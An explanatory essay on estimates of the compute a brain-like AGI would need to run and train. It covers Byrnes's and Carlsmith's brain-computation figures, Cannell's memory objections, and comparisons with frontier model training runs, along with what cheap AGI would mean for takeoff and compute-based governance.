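# How much compute brain-like AI would need, and what low requirements would mean for takeoff and governance

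## What is the argument that brain-like AI would need little compute?

Companies train the most capable AI systems of the 2020s in data centres with thousands of specialised chips. Some researchers think that a different method of building AI could avoid most of this computation. Their main evidence is the human brain, which learns languages, trades and sciences on about 20 watts. If engineers worked out how the brain learns and wrote a program that learns the same way, they might be able to run it on a few ordinary chips. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies this possibility, makes a stronger claim than most. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he guesses that an AI with human abilities and human speed would need "something like one consumer gaming GPU", the graphics chip in a home computer, and that the same hardware would be enough to train it from scratch.

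The guess matters because of what such an AI could do. Researchers use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can work out unfamiliar tasks across all domains about as well as a capable human, and superintelligence to mean AI far better than humans in essentially all domains. Many plans for controlling these systems assume that only a few firms with giant data centres could build them, so governments can monitor them by watching the data centres. An AGI that could run on a gaming computer would invalidate that assumption.

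### Counting computation

Training produces an AI system by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until the system performs well. Inference means running the system afterwards. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict text, then goes through further training with feedback and reinforcement learning before it is deployed. Training and inference are less separate in people, who keep learning while they work.

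A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Amounts of computation are measured in FLOP, and speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a chip for gaming PCs, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 (83 trillion) FLOP/s, so in a year of continuous running it would perform about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP. "Training compute" is the total number of FLOP that developers use to train a system.

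The quantities are so large and uncertain that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An error of three orders of magnitude is the difference between one chip and a thousand.

Data efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, is easily confused with compute efficiency, which is how few FLOP it needs. A learner can often get by with less data by using more compute on each example. The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, an idealised mathematical procedure that weighs every computable explanation of what it has observed and favours the simpler ones. It would learn from very little data but need infinite compute. Byrnes gives a more practical example in the discussion beneath *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay that disputes his views. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games,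 played some 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 of those games to learn the rules from a real simulator and had played the rest "in its head", it would have seemed extremely data-efficient but still used 40 million games' worth of compute.

So we can't conclude that a child's way of learning takes little compute to run just because a child learns from fewer words than an LLM does. Byrnes accepts this, and wrote in the same discussion that his low figure rests mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain performs and only secondarily on how little data it needs.

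### Copying the method without the neurons

In this debate, a brain-like algorithm is a learning method built on the principles by which the brain learns. Running one could take far less compute than simulating the brain's neurons. Byrnes explains why with a pocket calculator analogy, first used in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which takes nanoseconds. It can also simulate a calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, as the chip multiplies them. The simulation gives the same answer but is slower by orders of magnitude, because the laptop has to track thousands of transistors and wires as they change from moment to moment.

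His biological example is the central pattern generator, a small circuit of neurons that produces a rhythm. One such circuit might consist of 30 neurons that pass a wave of activity around a loop. An engineer could simulate all 30 neurons and their connections, or write one line of code, y = sin(ωt + φ), that describes the wave.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes suggests that a sensible implementation of the brain's method might need about 100 times less computation than a simulation of its neurons. He doesn't derive this factor, but draws an analogy with programs that imitate the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console that ran at roughly 3 megahertz. He recounts that a programmer trying to reproduce the console's behaviour perfectly struggled to make his program keep pace on a PC a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s people had played the same games on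 25-megahertz PCs, using programs that copied the console imperfectly but well enough.

All these shortcuts depend on knowing what the machinery computes. An engineer can skip simulating the transistors because everyone knows what multiplication is. Nobody yet knows, in the same sense, what the cortex computes, the folded outer layer of the brain that does most of our thinking. Byrnes acknowledges that dozens of theories contradict one another and that the simulations people have built from them are toy models.

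Byrnes uses "brain-like" to describe AI that is closer to AlphaZero than to an LLM. Like AlphaZero, it would start out knowing nothing and build up its knowledge, but it would learn about the whole world instead of a board game. LLMs are also neural networks, loosely inspired by neurons, but they aren't brain-like in this sense because their power comes largely from imitating human text.

### The chain of premises

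Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The brain is an existence proof. Humans are physical systems that learn to farm, write software and found companies, so at least one learning algorithm with that range exists.
2. The brain's computation is modest. Byrnes regards 10^14 FLOP/s, close to the speed of the RTX 4090, as a generous upper limit on what human-level AI needs.
3. People can discover the brain's learning method and run it on chips at no more than the brain's own cost.
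4. Training would therefore be cheap. It would take about as much computation as a brain performs between birth and adulthood.
5. Very capable AI could therefore arrive suddenly, many actors could build it, and rules that track large amounts of computing power would lose their grip.

The argument depends most on its third step, which Byrnes supports with his idea of a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He argues that the human genome is rather small, so whatever it specifies about the brain's algorithm must be compact. He adds that evolution had little time to add complicated machinery after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Humans also went on to invent computers and rockets without any change to the brain's design, though life on the savannah had hardly prepared them for either. He concludes that a small team could write down the core of the method once they understood it.

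The fourth step also depends on how much compute training takes, because hardware that can run a system cannot always train it. Byrnes observes that raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. He notes that the writer Holden Karnofsky has suggested the same ratio might be several hundred million for AI systems like today's LLMs. With the brain's ratio, anyone who can afford to run the system can nearly afford to train it. Training on a single chip at human speed would take 20 years, so Byrnes expects developers to speed up the program and divide the work so that training lasts perhaps a couple of weeks. If each chip matched one brain, this would take about 500 chips.

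If an early premise is false, the later ones fail too, though not always completely. Suppose the brain performs a thousand times more computation than Byrnes believes. Someone could still find its method, but they would need a thousand chips where he expects one, which would rule out hobbyists but still leave many companies able to do it. Suppose instead that the computation is modest but human learning depends on a mass of detail that evolution built in over millions of generations. Engineers then could not build AI that learns with as little compute as a brain until they had reproduced that detail, and reproducing it might take far more compute than a lifetime of learning.

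An AGI might need a data centre to train but only a gaming PC to run. Byrnes doubts that this would change much in practice. He argues that someone would eventually leak the trained system and that others could then adapt it cheaply.

The consequences in the last step also have separate requirements. Low training compute is enough to make a compute threshold ineffective, meaning an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties. For many actors to take part, the method must also become public, because otherwise only its discoverer can use it. A sharp takeoff, in which AI goes from modest importance to superintelligence within months or less, requires both low compute and little remaining research between the first impressive version and a superhuman one. Someone could therefore accept that brain-like AI would need little compute and still expect it to arrive gradually.

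### How the idea developed

In the early 1970s, the standard view among AI researchers was that they already had enough hardware. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, held that existing computers would suffice for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. His student Hans Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that, while trying to make a computer see, he found the machine far too slow even for basic vision. Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^12 operations per second, while the computers available to AI researchers managed 10^6. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he thought this millionfold gap could close within ten years.

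It did not, and his estimate of the brain's speed rose as well, to 10^13 in the mid-1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. By then he expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach that speed by about 2030. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argued that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, used similar estimates in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, drew a graph on which a $1,000 computer first equals one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion.

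These forecasts estimated when computers would match the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, focused instead on the algorithm. In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, he described a "brain in a box in a basement" team that finds a few key insights, builds an AI on them and lets it absorb what it needs from the internet. He thought one or two insights about the mind's architecture might be enough. His opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, replied that a head contains millions of algorithms and that laptops would acquire them gradually. Hanson added that plenty of people have a computer in the basement, so the winning team would need an enormous design advantage to beat all the others.

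Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, then succeeded by a route that neither man had stressed. In a 2021 written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky conceded that he had not foreseen developers getting powerful abilities by using 10,000 chips on a problem. He still believed that intelligence itself needs little hardware. When Ngo asked how far better algorithms could stretch existing machines, Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level thought onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He supposed that human programmers might fit it onto a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or a thousand years of trying.

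Byrnes quotes these remarks in his 2023 essay but declines to defend them. He thinks a 286 could not keep up with a video feed and has too little memory to hold what a person knows. Whether AGI could run on a 286 makes no difference for policy, because an AGI that fits on a gaming PC is already about as hard to govern.

Byrnes had begun making his own case two years earlier, in a reply to Ajeya Cotra. Her 2020 draft report on AI timelines included a "lifetime anchor", the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. This was about 10^24 FLOP, which would have cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra gave this scenario a weight of only 5%. Byrnes asked what would follow if the brain used a learning algorithm quite unlike deep learning, which people could understand but had not yet discovered. He thought it plausible, meaning more than roughly 25% likely, that training would then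 cost less than $10 million. The result would be a massive compute overhang, in which people already had far more hardware than the new algorithm needed and could put it to use at once.

The 2023 essay was mainly about inference and covered training only in a short note at the end. Byrnes gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 would be enough to run an AGI at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years refining the algorithm. He counted an AGI as "human-level" only if it could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, focuses on training. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need a thousand times less training compute than developers were using for LLMs in 2022, and he estimates that tens of thousands of actors would be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known. He does not argue for the hardware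 figure again but refers readers to the 2023 essay.

Byrnes draws on both sides of the old debate. He accepts roughly Moravec's estimate of the brain's compute and, because cheap chips now reach it, concludes, as McCarthy did, that only the ideas are missing.

### The main lines of opposition

Some critics think the hardware figure is too low. In January 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was that an AGI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes considers this too high by at least three and a half orders of magnitude. Jacob Cannell, who also reasons from the brain, expects training to take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory it would need.

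Others accept that the brain runs on little compute but deny that engineers can match it. One such view is that evolution did the part of the learning that took the most compute, over millions of lifetimes, and left the results in the brain's structure. Hanson raises a related objection, that a mind is made of innumerable useful pieces and so has no compact core for anyone to discover. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes most of the brain's apparent advantage to unfair comparisons, in which a teenager with years of experience is compared with a network that starts from nothing. It also argues that most ways to close the remaining gap would take more compute than today's leading systems use.

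Another objection, from Cotra, is that several rich companies could already have paid for a lifetime's worth of computation by 2019, yet none had produced such a system. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has long made a similar argument that very profitable technologies rarely appear in one leap, because someone usually finds a worse version first. Byrnes replied to Cotra that a company can't pay to train an algorithm that nobody has invented.

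Cannell also disagrees about the takeoff. In *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, he argues that the brain already works close to practical physical limits, so matching it would use up most of the room for improvement and progress beyond human level would be slower.

The largest group of opponents expects LLMs to lead to superintelligence by a fairly continuous path. Byrnes estimates that this group includes more than 95% of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance. They can still accept that there is an algorithm that needs less compute. Many of them expect LLMs to reach superintelligence before any rival method matters, or expect LLM-based agents to discover the rival method themselves, as one more advance in the research they are already doing.

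## How much computation does a human brain perform?

Byrnes based his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a longer and more cautious study by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and estimated computing speeds that he thinks would be enough, given the right software, for any cognitive task a human brain can do. Nobody has measured such a speed, and the estimates don't assume that neurons do anything like floating-point arithmetic.

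He compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You might calculate that 100,000 bricks are enough to replace the steel, but you still wouldn't know the smallest number that would work. Similarly, estimates from the brain can show that a computer is fast enough, but they are much weaker evidence that a slower one would fail.

### Counting the signals between neurons

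Carlsmith tried four methods and put most weight on the mechanistic method, which counts the signals brain cells send one another and estimates how many FLOP it takes to reproduce each one.

The brain has about 100 billion neurons. A neuron collects signals along branches called dendrites. If its voltage passes a threshold, it fires, sending an electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. At each synapse, the spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A lot of chemistry also goes on inside each cell, but Carlsmith reasons that it can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a program that reproduces those signals accurately can leave out the rest.

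Most estimates give each neuron between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. Carlsmith assumes that each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Many older estimates used much higher rates, some around 100 per second, but the brain's energy supply seems to rule those out. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

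Multiplying the two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. Modeling each arrival takes at least one FLOP, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP, which covers another researcher's estimate of 40 FLOP for modeling how a spike's effect builds and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves some room for complications Carlsmith may have missed.

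| Part of the sum | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s for synapses** | 10^13 | 10^17 |
| **FLOP/s for deciding when neurons fire** | 10^13 | 10^17 |
| **FLOP/s for learning** | under 10^13 | 10^17 |

The program must also work out when each neuron fires. At the low end, this takes one simple operation per neuron every 10 milliseconds, or 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A popular simplified model of a spiking neuron takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The high estimate uses the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes how charged particles flow through the cell's membrane and takes 120 FLOP per 0.1 milliseconds. Carlsmith expects that many computational neuroscientists would consider this much detail unnecessary.

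Learning is among the least certain parts of the estimate, because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain does it. Carlsmith considered several possibilities. Under the simplest rules, a synapse grows stronger or weaker according to the activity on either side of it, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. The methods engineers use to train artificial networks roughly double or triple the computation needed to run the network, depending on how one counts, and Carlsmith's rough figure is a factor of two. Some changes in the brain, such as the growth of new synapses, are so rare that they should add little. He therefore allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning too, which is within the range he had already set for synapses.

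He adds nothing to his estimate for the brain's other forms of signalling, such as chemicals that drift between cells, or for the non-neuronal cells called glia. Most of these signals are slower or less precisely aimed than spikes. A non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, according to one study he cites, so glia are unlikely to perform most of the brain's computation.

The resulting estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Running at its nominal speed, an RTX 4090 would need about an eighth of its capacity to match the low end, while matching the high end would take about 1,200 cards.

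Carlsmith's estimate depends heavily on counting work only when a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse once per millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. The estimate may also describe the brain at the wrong level of detail. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying his method to the V100, an Nvidia chip with 2 × 10^10 transistors that runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

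The brain estimate could be inflated in the same way. Recordings suggest that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons can often be described with about ten variables, so modelling each neuron separately may be wasteful. But nobody can yet show that even a neuron-by-neuron model would work. Biologists had mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulation yet behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

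### Estimates from vision, energy and communication

Carlsmith's other methods avoid counting synapses, though each has a weak point. The functional method measures the computation a computer uses to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a summary of the longer study, describes two attempts to do this with the retina. In one, Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes about 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so his estimate implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

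However, the retina does more than find edges. For example, it anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the signals that the retina sends to the brain, and scaling up from these networks to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his main range is too low. The networks may be much larger than the task requires, since their designers weren't trying to find the smallest one that worked.

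Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image classifier from around 2020 used about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures per second, so matching their speed would take about 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle estimate assumes that such recognition occupies 1% of the visual cortex and that matching human accuracy would take 100 times more computation than the classifier used. Scaled up to the whole brain, this gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up". It isn't clear that the 1% figure has a right answer, and he compares looking for one to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

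The limit method starts from the brain's power supply of 20 watts. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends on the temperature. At that minimum, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If each operation erased 8 bits, an ideal computer with the same power supply could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s. Matching the brain could in theory take more than this, because it's possible to do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked about this limit still expected the true requirement to be far lower. One reason, which Byrnes gives in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, is that a nerve fibre uses energy all along its length to carry a spike from one place to another, which involves no computation.

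Finally, the communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain does this no better than a V100, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith vetted neither estimate, and they differ by at least a factor of 100, so the method can settle little so far.

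Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. That is roughly the speed of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip or twelve RTX 4090s. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. Within the mechanistic method, he finds the reasons to go below his range more convincing than the reasons to go above it. But he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures.

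### Byrnes's lower figure

In his essay, Byrnes lowers several of the numbers in the mechanistic estimate. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15. He traces the higher number to an unexplained figure in a talk and to a calculation that rounded several quantities up and treated every neuron as if it had as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess for the firing rate than 1, because the neurons that fire fastest are small and account for few of the synapses. He settles on 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses per second.

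He then allows one FLOP for each arrival instead of up to 100. In support, he cites a paper on what dendrites might compute in the cortex, which he summarises as little more than combinations of AND and OR. A chip could do that with much less than one FLOP per spike. He suspects dendrites do other things too, so he offers the paper only as a suggestive example.

These changes bring the total down to 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Byrnes then applies his hundredfold discount for not simulating neurons, which would lower it to between 10^11 and 10^12. He expects some further savings because an AI scientist doesn't need a sense of smell, and because evolution has had almost no time to adapt brains to science. He therefore calls 10^14 a "very conservative upper bound". Readers can accept this bound without the hundredfold discount, unless they think each spike takes 100 FLOP.

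Carlsmith's and Byrnes's central figures are closer than their conclusions suggest. Carlsmith's 10^15 is only ten times Byrnes's bound, which is the difference between one gaming card and about a dozen. They differ more in how uncertain they are. Carlsmith's plausible range extends to a thousand times the figure that Byrnes considers generous, while Byrnes is 75% confident that one RTX 4090 would be enough. Byrnes is 85% confident that a high-end gaming PC bought in 2033 would be enough if the AGI is allowed to run at a fifth of human speed.

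### Whether one neuron is a network in itself

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from work on single neurons. In a 2020 preprint that Carlsmith discusses, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical pyramidal cell from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run. If every neuron in the brain needed a network like this, the total would be about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 20 million times Byrnes's bound.

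The researchers also traced the difficulty to one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. When they removed its effects from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could predict the cell's output. The response of NMDA receptors depends on the local voltage, so inputs that reach the same stretch of dendrite together can have a larger effect than they would separately.

Carlsmith takes the result seriously but doesn't think it shows that a brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s. Beniaguev's team thought a smaller network could probably make the same predictions. They also required the network to predict both the cell's voltage and the exact timing of its spikes, and nobody knows whether thinking depends on that much precision. Most importantly, predicting a system can take far more computation than the system usefully performs, as when a supercomputer forecasts a hurricane.

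Dario Amodei, then advising Open Philanthropy, suggested that modeling dendrites may add little compute because they branch like a tree, so each branch can combine only the inputs that reach it. Carlsmith works through an example with 1,000 inputs. Modeling a neuron that adds them up and applies one threshold-like operation takes 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own operation, raises this to 1,120. The increase is less certain to be small if the program has to recompute every branch at every millisecond, including when no spikes arrive.

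Beniaguev's team proposed trying to teach a real neuron to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. This would be more informative than further simulations, since success would be strong evidence that single neurons are powerful computers. Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical that the experiment would work.

### Sparse brains and dense chips

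Cannell accepts that about 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses each second, but he objects in the discussion beneath *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that an RTX 4090 can't do that much *useful* work on a brain-like network. A graphics chip reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, completely filled tables of numbers. In the brain, most of the possible links between neurons don't exist, and most of the existing ones are silent at any moment.

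To run such a network on a chip built for full tables, a programmer would fill the gaps with zeros. Cannell estimates that this turns 10^14 synapses into at least 10^15 table entries. Updating every entry 100 times per second takes at least 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure, and most of those operations multiply by zero.

He also points out that the chip would spend much of its time waiting for data. It can do arithmetic far faster than it can fetch numbers from its memory, so it works efficiently only if it uses each number many times per fetch. Developers can achieve this by running many copies of a system together, but a single mind running in real time would use each connection strength only about once per fetch. Cannell estimates that it would have to read about 10^14 bytes per second, while the RTX 4090's memory delivers 10^12, so one mind would need about 100 cards.

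Carlsmith noticed the problem of multiplying by zero but left it out of his estimate, treating it as an engineering challenge that some new chips were already designed to address. That is reasonable when estimating how much computation a brain's work involves. But Byrnes's claim is about a particular gaming card, so the chip's design matters as much as the FLOP count.

Byrnes replies that AI based on the brain's method needn't store a number for every synapse. If a person's knowledge fits in much less memory, the chip has far less data to fetch. The disagreement about speed therefore depends largely on how much an AGI would need to store.

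### How much a brain needs to store

At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses would need 100 terabytes of memory. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes and an H100 has 80, so storing them all would take about 1,250 H100s. That is close to Cannell's figure of about 1,000 GPUs for training. Such a cluster could do the arithmetic for about 1,000 minds at once if they shared the same connection strengths.

Byrnes thinks that counting synapses greatly overstates how much people know. He starts with GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, and guesses that it could be compressed to about 100 gigabytes with little loss of quality. He also guesses that it holds 100 times more knowledge of things such as vocabulary, gossip and entomology than any one person does, which leaves about one gigabyte of such knowledge per person. If this occupies about a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes. As a check,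 he notes that permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would give about the same amount.

This works out to one bit per thousand synapses. Byrnes suggests some reasons why the brain might need so many synapses per bit. Each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately, whereas a program can learn once and reuse the result everywhere. Synapses also perform calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses.

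An RTX 4090 could read through all 10 gigabytes of a person's knowledge 100 times per second. Byrnes doubts that an AGI would need to do this. People often miss a connection until someone jogs their memory, which suggests that most of what they know is inactive at any moment.

One commenter objected that Byrnes had assumed his conclusion by taking for granted that a 2022 LLM already held everything human-level language requires, when the capacity needed for human-level ability is what is in dispute. Byrnes asks in reply what the missing information would be. Programs that recognise speech, label images or control robots do at least a decent job, and he believes each would compress to less than a gigabyte. He thinks people outperform such systems mainly at working out things they don't yet know how to do, and he attributes this more to how people learn than to how much information they have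 stored.

Cannell's deeper objection is that a compact memory takes more computation to use. A program can describe a three-dimensional scene with a small neural network, but it must run the whole network to find the colour of a single point. A large lookup table gives the answer almost at once. On this view, the brain uses extra synapses to save computation, and an engineer who compressed its knowledge into 10 gigabytes would need more FLOP to use it.

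Byrnes tested Cannell's argument against GPT-3. He assumes that the language areas make up a tenth of the cortex, that the cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, so a thought uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimates that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 use 3 × 10^11 FLOP. On these figures GPT-3, the more compact system, uses a tenth as much compute, the opposite of what Cannell's argument predicts. Cannell replied that if the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, which is also within Byrnes's range, the language areas use about as much compute as GPT-3. The comparison also assumes that a thought and a pass through GPT-3 accomplish similar amounts, which neither man can check.

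Byrnes later weakened his memory estimate in a June 2024 correction prompted by Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books alone might come to 3 gigabytes when compressed, and Peek knew phone books too. Byrnes is now comfortable saying only that people store less than about 100 gigabytes. He maintains that this makes little difference to his conclusion, but it leaves him much less margin. A store of 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in an RTX 4090's own memory, so the program would have to keep most of it elsewhere in the PC and fetch what it needed through a slower connection. That could still work if most knowledge lies dormant, but his conclusion would then depend much more on that assumption.

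Byrnes also concedes that a learner may need more capacity than its finished knowledge takes up. He pictures the cortex keeping track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. He expects an AGI to keep learning as it works, so it would need room for these hypotheses too. He guesses that they matter for less than 1% of the brain's signals, so the AGI could usually work from a small, compressed store and consult the larger one only occasionally.

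Byrnes lowered his probabilities slightly after Cannell read a draft of the essay. But he ranks memory only third among the ways he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, behind "unknown unknowns". He ranks first the possibility that researchers will miss some important principle the brain uses to save computation, but will still build AGI by using far more hardware.

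## How does a human lifetime of learning compare with a frontier training run?

A person's training compute is roughly the brain's speed multiplied by the time it takes to grow up. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. At Byrnes's upper limit of 10^14 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP over those years. Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 gives 6 × 10^23, and the top of his main range, 10^17, gives 6 × 10^25. Excluding eight hours of sleep a night would lower each total by a third, which hardly matters when the speed is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

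A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its time. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computing power behind AI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Lifetime or training run | FLOP | Lifetimes at 10^14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
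| 20 years at 10^14 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^22 | 1 |
| 20 years at 10^15 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^23 | 10 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10^24 | 16 |
| GPT-4 (2022) | 2 × 10^25 | 320 |
| 20 years at 10^17 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^25 | 1,000 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | up to 10^26 | up to 1,600 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 1 to 6 × 10^26 | 2,000 to 9,000 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 8,000 |

Developers seldom publish these numbers, so most are estimates. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the data centre than about the FLOP, and estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The range in the table assumes the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed. For some other models, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. These estimates can't show how much compute a given level of skill requires, because they are themselves calculated from measured skill.

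In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave a rare official figure for training compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, the company disclosed that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for exceptions. He supposes that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for the model whose training the company has postponed to January 2027.

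The only figure available for OpenAI's GPT-6 is a chip count. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026). If each chip were only as fast as an H100, which understates Blackwell's speed, 100,000 of them running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

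Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold per year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Individual models don't always follow the trend. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 once experiments are included. The training figures in the table cover only final runs and leave out experiments. The lifetime totals cover only one person's learning and leave out the evolution that shaped the brain beforehand.

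### The lifetime anchor

Cotra's lifetime anchor uses this comparison to forecast that developers might build human-level AI at about the time they can afford as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime. Her figure is 10^24 FLOP, which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in 32 years. She treated it as one of several possible guides, alongside far larger totals such as the computation performed by evolution.

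GPT-4 used 20 times as much compute as the anchor but couldn't complete a long project on its own. So the simplest version of the forecast, that enough compute brings human-level AI whatever the method, was wrong. Most of the Claude models of 2026 used at most 100 times the anchor, and Grok 4 used 500 times. Someone who thinks the models of 2026 are close to human level could conclude that the anchor was about two orders of magnitude too low for deep learning. Byrnes doesn't conclude this, because nobody has yet invented the algorithm he has in mind.

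Whether a shortage of compute could explain a model's failings also depends on the brain estimate. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, GPT-4 was trained with only a third of a human lifetime's compute, so a shortage could still explain its failings. That explanation doesn't work for the largest models, since Grok 4 used about eight lifetimes' worth even at 10^17 FLOP/s.

How much less efficient these runs were than a brain is harder to judge, because a person and an LLM learn different things. GPT-4 learned dozens of languages and the basics of most professions, but it never learned to walk or tie a shoelace. If GPT-4 held 100 times more factual knowledge than one person, as Byrnes guessed GPT-3 did, then it used 320 lifetimes of compute to learn what 100 people know from books, or roughly three lifetimes per person. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, GPT-4 would have used less compute per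 person's worth of knowledge than a brain does. This comparison is too generous to GPT-4, since knowing many facts is not the same as being able to work out new ones, but the raw ratio of 320 is unfair to GPT-4 because it ignores how broadly it learned.

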